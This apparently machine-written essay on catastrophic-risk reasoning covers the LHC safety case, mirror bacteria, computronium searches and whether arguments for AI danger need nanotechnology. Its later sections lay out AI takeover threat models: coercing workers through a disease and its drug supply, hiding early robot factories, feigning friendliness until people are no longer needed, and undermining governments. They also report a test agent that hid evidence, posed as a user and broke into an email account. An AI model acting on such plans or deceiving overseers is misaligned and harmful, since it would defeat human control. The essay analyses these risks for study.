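Serious mistakes are common enough to matter. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. An influential safety analysis for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, far above the risk of two in a billion per year that the analysis calculated. The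 collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the problem of observer selection in its safety case.

Ord and colleagues thought that the safety report from CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, couldn't settle the question without further analysis. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no good argument for a figure that low. But even if the safety argument were flawed, a dangerous black hole would still require several unlikely departures from known physics, which is a reason to expect the chance of disaster given a flaw to be small but doesn't provide a way to calculate it.

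The best remedy for a possible flaw in a safety argument is a second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's three layers of argument for this reason. They also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and setting up one team to assess the risk and another to attack the assessment.

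Freitas's heat calculation changed a good deal once corrected, which shows the value of such checks. The formula also reduces extreme confidence in disaster. If an argument makes a catastrophe 99.9 percent certain but has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 20 percent chance if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is about 92 percent. The chance of avoiding the catastrophe is then about 80 times the 0.1 percent that the argument implies.

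### How mirror life reached policymakers

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would be reversed. The laws of chemistry are almost exactly the same for mirror images, so the bacterium should grow and copy itself as well as the ordinary one it is modeled on, provided it can find suitable food. Evolution works in small steps and could not have reversed all the molecules at once, so there has been no natural test of whether such an organism would be safe.

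In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists from nine countries (by the count of the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genetics laboratory) published a 300-page technical report on mirror bacteria and a short article in Science. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that some of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and that most were skeptical about the danger at first.

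The group separated what scientists had already done from what remained. Chemists could make some large mirror-image proteins and long stretches of mirror-image genetic material, but nobody had built even an ordinary living cell entirely from nonliving parts. The group concluded that mirror life was probably at least ten years away and would need large investments and major advances.

They then examined each defense. Immune systems recognize many invaders by the shapes of their molecules, and experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that normally infect bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators and natural antibiotics might fail too. New drugs or resistant crops could protect some people and places, but nobody could spread such defenses through every ecosystem. Scientists could make the bacteria dependent on artificial nutrients,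 much as Drexler proposed for replicators in 1986. But evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and someone else could deliberately remove it.

Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, quote the technical report's warning that mirror organisms could "directly drive vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction". The evidence for these forecasts is weaker than the evidence about the technical barriers, because nobody can test how a mirror bacterium would spread without making one. Adamala's group acknowledged the uncertainty and invited other experts to look for errors. Meanwhile, it recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to support such attempts. It wanted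 most research on individual mirror molecules to continue, since they may be useful as medicines and are not dangerous in the same way.

The proposal would sacrifice little because mirror bacteria have few benefits that scientists cannot get by other means, but turning it into policy has been difficult. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reported that by June 2026 some scientists were pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. A month later, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that preventing the creation of mirror life was proving more difficult than people might expect. In November 2026, the research organization RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), which estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

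Mirror life and gray goo both pass the test of physical possibility, and neither exists. Mirror life was taken seriously within two years because its critics could identify the missing steps and the defenses that would fail. Nobody can write a comparable list for a diamondoid replicator, since most of its parts have no working counterpart.

### Looking for computronium in the sky

If intelligent systems often turn planets into computers around their stars, astronomers might be able to see the results. A structure that encloses a star must give off the star's energy as heat. The wavelength at which a warm object shines most brightly is about

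λ = 2,900 / T micrometers,

where T is its temperature in kelvins. At 300 K that is about 10 micrometers, in the infrared. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, reports that searches with two infrared space telescopes, IRAS and ISO, found no such structures. He warns that the dust around young stars and red giants looks similar.

In one of the largest searches for shells around stars, published in 2009, Fermilab physicist Richard Carrigan examined about 11,000 infrared sources recorded by the IRAS telescope. IRAS could have detected a complete shell around any of roughly a million Sun-like stars, but he found only a few weak candidates. In 2024 Project Hephaistos, a Swedish-led team, checked about five million stars for partial shells and found seven candidates, all small red stars. Radio astronomers then found signs that the extra infrared light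 from some of them came from distant, dusty galaxies behind them. In 2015 another team examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none that turned more than 85 percent of its starlight into waste heat.

If a search that would detect every example finds none among n stars, the fraction of stars with one is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. If none of Carrigan's candidates is real, fewer than about three in a million nearby Sun-like stars have a complete shell at the temperatures he could detect.

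The absence of visible civilizations is weak evidence about whether computronium is possible. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) describes three broad explanations for this absence. Intelligent life may rarely evolve, civilizations may be hard to detect, or they may not last long. An AI that destroyed its makers would not by itself explain the absence, because the AI could go on to build large structures of its own, though it might have no use for them.

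The best computers might be the hardest to find. The outer layer of Bradbury's Matrioshka brain could be as cold as 30 K, and would then emit mostly at about 100 micrometers, far from the wavelengths these searches relied on. A single converted planet would be even fainter. The Earth absorbs less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a computer running on that energy would not noticeably change the star's infrared glow. Observer selection matters here too, because nobody could evolve in a region that such a system had already converted.

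Stevens and colleagues also suggest how astronomers might recognize a gray-goo planet. If replicators turned a quarter of an Earth-like planet's biomass into micron-sized machines, the remains would form dust clouds and dunes of unusually uniform grains. A surface of small grains looks brighter when the light source is directly behind the observer, because each grain then hides its own shadow. This effect brightens the full Moon by about 40 percent, and it might brighten a planet covered in dead replicators by a similar amount just before the planet passed behind its star.

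Rain and rivers would bury the evidence of gray goo within several thousand years. If gray goo struck a planet once in ten billion years and stayed visible for 5,000, an astronomer looking at that planet at a random moment would have a one-in-two-million chance of seeing it. Natural dust could also produce some of the same signs. Finding no gray-goo planets would therefore be very weak evidence that the scenario never happens.

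### What experts have guessed

The best-known estimate of the risk from nanotechnology comes from an informal survey that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. The median estimates of the chance of human extinction before 2100 were 5 percent from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 0.5 percent from a nanotechnology accident, and 5 percent from superintelligent AI.

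Neither nanotechnology figure is an estimate for gray goo, because the weapons need not copy themselves and an accident could take other forms. The participants had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and few people in any field had relevant experience of a technology that did not exist. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt. They left out blank answers, but some participants may have meant a blank as zero, which would make the published medians too high. The survey is better evidence of what one group of interested people thought in 2008 than of the risk.

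The 2015 interviews behind GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* are more informative about the reasons for disagreement. GiveWell spoke with Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and the neurotechnology researcher Adam Marblestone. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerously powerful form of the technology might be possible within a decade, given heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer. Phoenix thought someone would probably try to make gray goo eventually, but he and Drexler worried more about other dangers. Jones and Marblestone called a gray goo catastrophe distant and perhaps unlikely.

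The investment did not arrive, so the lack of such factories today does not refute Drexler and Phoenix's conditional forecast. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) identify scaling up from tiny structures to large ones as a huge remaining barrier. They also complain that writers have concentrated on extreme outcomes and neglected the technologies that would have to come first. The interviewees agreed that, unless the work took place in secret, someone watching the field closely would be extremely unlikely to miss the approach of dangerous capabilities.

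### Five questions for both scenarios

The physicists and biologists in these cases asked more specific questions than whether a disaster was possible. The answers to those questions for gray goo and computronium are below.

| Question | Gray goo | Computronium |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone specified the mechanism? | In part. Drexler and Freitas described components and sizes, but nobody has a complete design for a machine that can feed and copy itself in the wild. | In outline only. Physicists know several limits on computing, but nobody has a design that approaches them, and the best design depends on the task. |
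| Do the energy and materials add up? | Yes, for slow or very efficient replicators. Waste heat rules out the fastest complete conversions, and some designs would run short of scarce elements. | Yes, for a computer that runs on sunlight. Heat limits it long before the supply of matter does, unless it rarely erases information. |
| Which steps have people demonstrated? | Placing carbon atoms on silicon, a pair at a time. Bacteria and algae show that microscopic replicators can exist, but not dry diamondoid ones. | Ordinary chips, and a test chip that recovers some of its energy. Nobody has converted matter on anything like a planetary scale. |
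| Is there a date? | No. The specialists whom GiveWell interviewed disagreed even about the manufacturing technology. | No. Current growth would reach the sunlight limit in about 38 years, but shortages of chips and power would probably slow it well before then. |
| Does observation bear on it? | A little. Bacteria have not consumed the living world, but evolution has tried only some kinds of replicator. | A little. Astronomers have confirmed no star-sized structures, but their searches would miss very cold ones and single planets. |

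## Does the case that AI is dangerous depend on either scenario?

Many people who warn about AI say that their case doesn't depend on gray goo or computronium. They use both as examples of what a superintelligence could do, and they would expect it to find another plan if one proved unworkable. Yudkowsky called his 2022 replicator scenario a lower bound for this reason.

Listeners still ask for details. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly, wrote in September 2026 that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey (Associated Press, *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, ABC News, 2026).

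### What a lower bound has to show

Written out in full, the lower-bound argument is:

1. A superintelligence could carry out a certain plan, such as spreading replicators through the air.
2. That plan would be enough to take the Earth from people.
3. If the superintelligence did something else, it would be because it had found a plan that suited it better.
4. Therefore it could take the Earth from people, by this plan or a better one.

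Suppose a video shows a weightlifter raising 150 kilograms, so the lifter's maximum is at least 150. If the video turns out to be fake, the lifter might still be able to raise 150 or even 200, but the proven minimum drops to the best lift that other evidence supports, which might be 60.

Similarly, a proof that diamondoid replicators cannot work would not show that AI is safe. But anyone relying on replicators as the first step in taking the Earth would then have to use the best plan that still works, which might be slower or might not succeed.

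A short formula shows how much can depend on this. Let q be the chance that a hostile superintelligence could build fast replicators, d₁ the chance of catastrophe if it could, and d₂ the chance if it couldn't. The overall chance of catastrophe from such an AI is

P = q·d₁ + (1 − q)·d₂.

Suppose two people agree that there is a 50 percent chance that replicators are possible, and a 90 percent chance that AI is dangerous if they are. The first person thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI is dangerous even if replicators are impossible. Her overall estimate is 85 percent, and learning that replicators are impossible would lower it only to 80. The second person puts that chance at 10 percent, so his overall estimate is 50 percent, and the same discovery would lower it to 10. The case for danger therefore depends much more on replicators for the second person than for the first, even though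 they agree about how likely replicators are to be possible.

MIRI summarizes its case in five points, none of which mentions nanotechnology: (1) there is no ceiling on AI at the human level, (2) superintelligent AI will very probably pursue goals, (3) those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, (4) building such an AI would be lethally dangerous, and (5) governments could still prevent the catastrophe if they responded aggressively enough. Without replicators, the fourth point holds only if d₂ is high.

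One can defend a high value by arguing from general ability. A beginner who refutes one of a grandmaster's possible attacks should still expect to lose. This argument is reasonable, but without a specific plan that works, it no longer gives a lower bound. It also depends on the starting position. A grandmaster with only a king and a pawn will usually lose to a competent amateur with a full set of pieces, and an AI that needs people to run its power stations also starts with a serious handicap.

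### Why a pandemic is not enough

An engineered disease would require much less new technology than replicators, but Yudkowsky has said in an online discussion that it can't replace them in his own argument. An AI that killed everyone while people were still keeping its computers running would soon lose the computers, so it would need its own industry first. His example is algae that the AI has altered to build enough computing hardware for it to run on after people are gone.

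A replacement plan thus has to both overcome human resistance and take over the human work the AI depends on, but a disease does only the first.

Others in the discussion proposed ways around the problem. An AI could spread a disease and control the supply of a drug that holds it off without curing it, which would force a small workforce to maintain the hardware while the AI built something better. The disease in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a similar role. Or the AI could wait for people to build robots and data centers that run themselves. One participant added that most of the world economy feeds, houses and entertains people, so an AI would have to keep only a small part of it going.

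Yudkowsky answered that a moderately intelligent system could not rebuild a collapsed economy with existing robots, but he expected that a superintelligence could. If he is right about the superintelligence, nanotechnology is not essential even to his own version of the argument. But few people have studied how many robots, chips and spare parts such an AI would need to get through the first years, and the discussion produced no estimate.

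### Robot factories that build robot factories

The forum post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that an AI could replace human industry even if Drexler's machines are impossible. It first suggests engineered organisms that build large machines. A gram of DNA can store roughly 215 petabytes, which is more than enough for the plans of a nuclear power station or a chip factory. If such organisms are also impossible, the post suggests ordinary robot factories equipped to copy themselves.

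Such factories are clearly physically possible in one sense, since human industry already makes everything it uses. It is harder to say how small and how fast a version without people could be. The post cites Carl Feynman for a doubling time of about five weeks. A commenter guessed that an ordinary machine shop would need about five years to make its own equipment, roughly 50 times as long, with much of that time spent on repetitive jobs such as making screws. The shop would still have to buy its electronics and some of its hardest tool materials. The commenter also asked why anyone should expect to skip the stage in which factories can copy most of themselves but still need supplies from the wider economy.

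Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, avoids the question of size by considering the whole economy at once. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list each industry's buildings and equipment. From these, Binder calculates how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and every industry's output went into building more industry. The mathematics comes from von Neumann, whose self-copying machine began the history of gray goo.

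A version with a single product shows the principle. Suppose that each dollar's worth of machinery makes y dollars' worth of new machinery per year, after replacing whatever has worn out, and that the owners reinvest a share s of it. The doubling time in years is then

ln 2 / (s·y).

If the owners reinvest everything, doubling every year requires y to be about 0.69, which means machinery has to produce a little over two-thirds of its own value each year. The present economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and because extra factories are of little use without workers.

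Binder's main results are:

- output doubles roughly every year if the economy reinvests everything;
- it still doubles in well under two years after allowing for the time that construction takes;
- it doubles every 20 months if half the output goes to people;
- it doubles in closer to two years if the economy gives up fossil fuels and production costs stay as they are now.

These figures assume AI that can do any human cognitive work at a competitive price, which Binder says current systems are not close to doing. They also assume American production methods from 2017 and no new technology. Better methods would speed up growth, while depleting the most accessible raw materials would slow it. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so Binder expects scarcer minerals to have little effect.

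The incentive to build would be strong, because a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. But the economy starts with plenty of consumer goods and few robots or machine tools to build them, so in Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

Binder also considers what happens if people still have to do one task in 20. Production could then grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, so the need for workers barely slows growth at first. That need matters much more to Yudkowsky's argument, because the AI could not yet run its factories without people.

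*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The current supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would limit production to about 500,000 per year. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids per year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Their estimate leaves out robots building robots and assumes that ordinary people run the factories, so it describes the slow beginning of Binder's process.

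Other researchers think growth could eventually be much faster. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week and the natural resources that might limit them. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories that copy themselves, and finally uses atomically precise manufacturing. Molecular nanotechnology comes last in this sequence, whereas in Yudkowsky's scenario the AI uses it to get an industry in the first place.

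Much of the case for very short doubling times rests on animals such as fruit flies, which multiply within days. *The industrial explosion* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2025) treated biological doubling times as an upper bound on how fast machines could multiply. A reader objected that they should be a lower bound, because evolution has no reason to find the fastest possible design. The reader is right that biology sets no maximum, but a fruit fly's speed is a minimum only for things like fruit flies, which do not make computer chips or power stations. Davidson has similarly argued that robot insects able to do an AI's work would need abilities that real insects have never had.

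### Ten doublings

The stock of robot arms gives a sense of the time involved. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 in 2025 and that annual production doubles every 98 months. If an arm lasts ten years, about 4 million are now in use. A thousand times as many would be 4 billion, or roughly one for every worker in the world. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(1,000) ≈ 10,

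so the increase takes ten years at a doubling time of one year. The table compares this with other rates.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's simplest replicator, with no limit on heat or food | 100 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Many strains of algae | 10 to 20 hours | 4 to 8 days |
| Robot factories, on Carl Feynman's estimate | 5 weeks | 50 weeks |
| Automated economy that reinvests everything (Binder) | 1 year | 10 years |
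| Automated economy that reinvests half (Binder) | 20 months | 17 years |
| Robot arms at the current trend (Denain and Rivière) | 98 months | 82 years |

The fourth row is too fast for an economy starting from today's equipment. If the first two doublings took four years and two years, as Binder expects for electricity, the total would be 14 years. The starting stock matters less than the doubling time. Reaching 4 billion from only the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 would take 18 doublings, eight more than from 4 million arms.

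An AI that wanted only to keep its own computers running might need far fewer than 4 billion robots. A hundredfold increase, to 400 million robot arms, takes fewer than seven doublings.

### What changes without the fast route

Fast replicators built in a hidden laboratory could cause a global disaster before anyone could organize a response. Robot factories would take years, even at the rates Binder calculates, and they need mines, power lines and a great deal of land. *If Drexler Is Wrong* suggests that an AI could build the first few in secret and then rely on exponential growth. The AI might manage to hide those first few, but the last ten doublings, which begin with 4 million robots in the example above, would be much harder to hide.

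A hostile AI would also depend on people for much longer, which would give it a strong reason to behave well. One commenter on the post expects that such an AI would seem like everybody's best friend and explain to investors and governments how much they could gain from robot factories. People would find out what it really wanted only when the factories could run without them. Years of good behavior would therefore be weaker evidence of good intentions than they appear.

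The same commenter sees an advantage in the delay. If an AI is only slightly more capable than people and has nothing better than robot factories, people might get "two or three shots at alignment", meaning chances to notice that its goals are wrong and correct them. They might get only one if the AI has fast replicators.

More time helps only if people use it, and Binder doubts that they would stop an industrial explosion. A country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them, since a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. People could therefore openly build, for profit, the industry that would later allow an AI to do without them. Another commenter is more hopeful and suggests that the first AIs more capable than people might insist on slowing down, because a superintelligence would be about as dangerous to them as to us,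 though nobody has good evidence either way.

Removing the fast route improves people's chance of survival if they are watching and willing to act. It should lower d₂ considerably for someone who trusts governments to watch and act, but only a little for someone who doesn't.

### Warnings that need no new machines

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human ratings, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His warning doesn't rely on nanotechnology. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals make the decisions that matter on Earth, and people are as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be against the US military.

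This definition doesn't require the AI to replace human workers. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover could also leave most people alive and working toward whatever the AI wanted. An AI could rule people long before it could do without them, just as human governments rule people they depend on. Yudkowsky's objection to the pandemic therefore doesn't apply here.

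Christiano called the chance "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continued as fast as possible, and hoped governments would lower it. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a few days later, he put the risk of takeover within one year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and the chance of superintelligence in that time at perhaps one in three if nobody slowed down.

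His main reason, which Geoffrey Hinton shares, is that companies train models by rewarding them for getting a high score, which does not teach them to want to help people (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). As models become more capable, they learn to get the score in ways nobody intended. Christiano gave an example from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the code's maintainers got in its way, it hid evidence, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to support its request, and broke into a maintainer's email.

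The example is good evidence that training can produce a system that deceives people to complete a task. It is much weaker evidence that such a system could defeat a government, which would be far better defended than a few volunteers. Christiano answers that an AI would not have to fight everyone at once. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that it could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI or the government was to blame. These tactics are possible with existing technology, and people already use them on each other. Whether an AI could use them well enough is an open question, and Christiano's percentages are his personal judgment about it.

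Other forecasters disagree mainly about timing. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance at more than 50 percent and Erdil at about 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave an AI dependent on human workers for more than a decade. Both agreed that even a 20 percent chance is high enough to need a serious plan.

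In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 10, 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They want institutional reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Their argument is persuasive about AI that works through companies and governments, but less so about a hostile AI acting on its own, which would not wait for organizations to adopt it, though it would still need their factories.

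Some critics reject the whole discussion. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help AI companies recruit. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* likewise calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed. Companies may well benefit from such stories, but Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965 and Yudkowsky was writing about converted matter in 2001, before those companies existed. A company's motive for repeating a warning also doesn't show that the warning is false. The critics' complaint is stronger against scenarios that nobody has tested, which still include gray goo and computronium.

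Many researchers are more worried about what people will do with AI, according to ABC News. The article cites a 2025 RAND report on two of the most familiar dangers. RAND's researchers concluded that AI could not then cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them had strict safeguards. They said this could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch. They also thought AI might transform the design of dangerous pathogens, but in their scenario for a biological attack, people still planned and carried out the attack.
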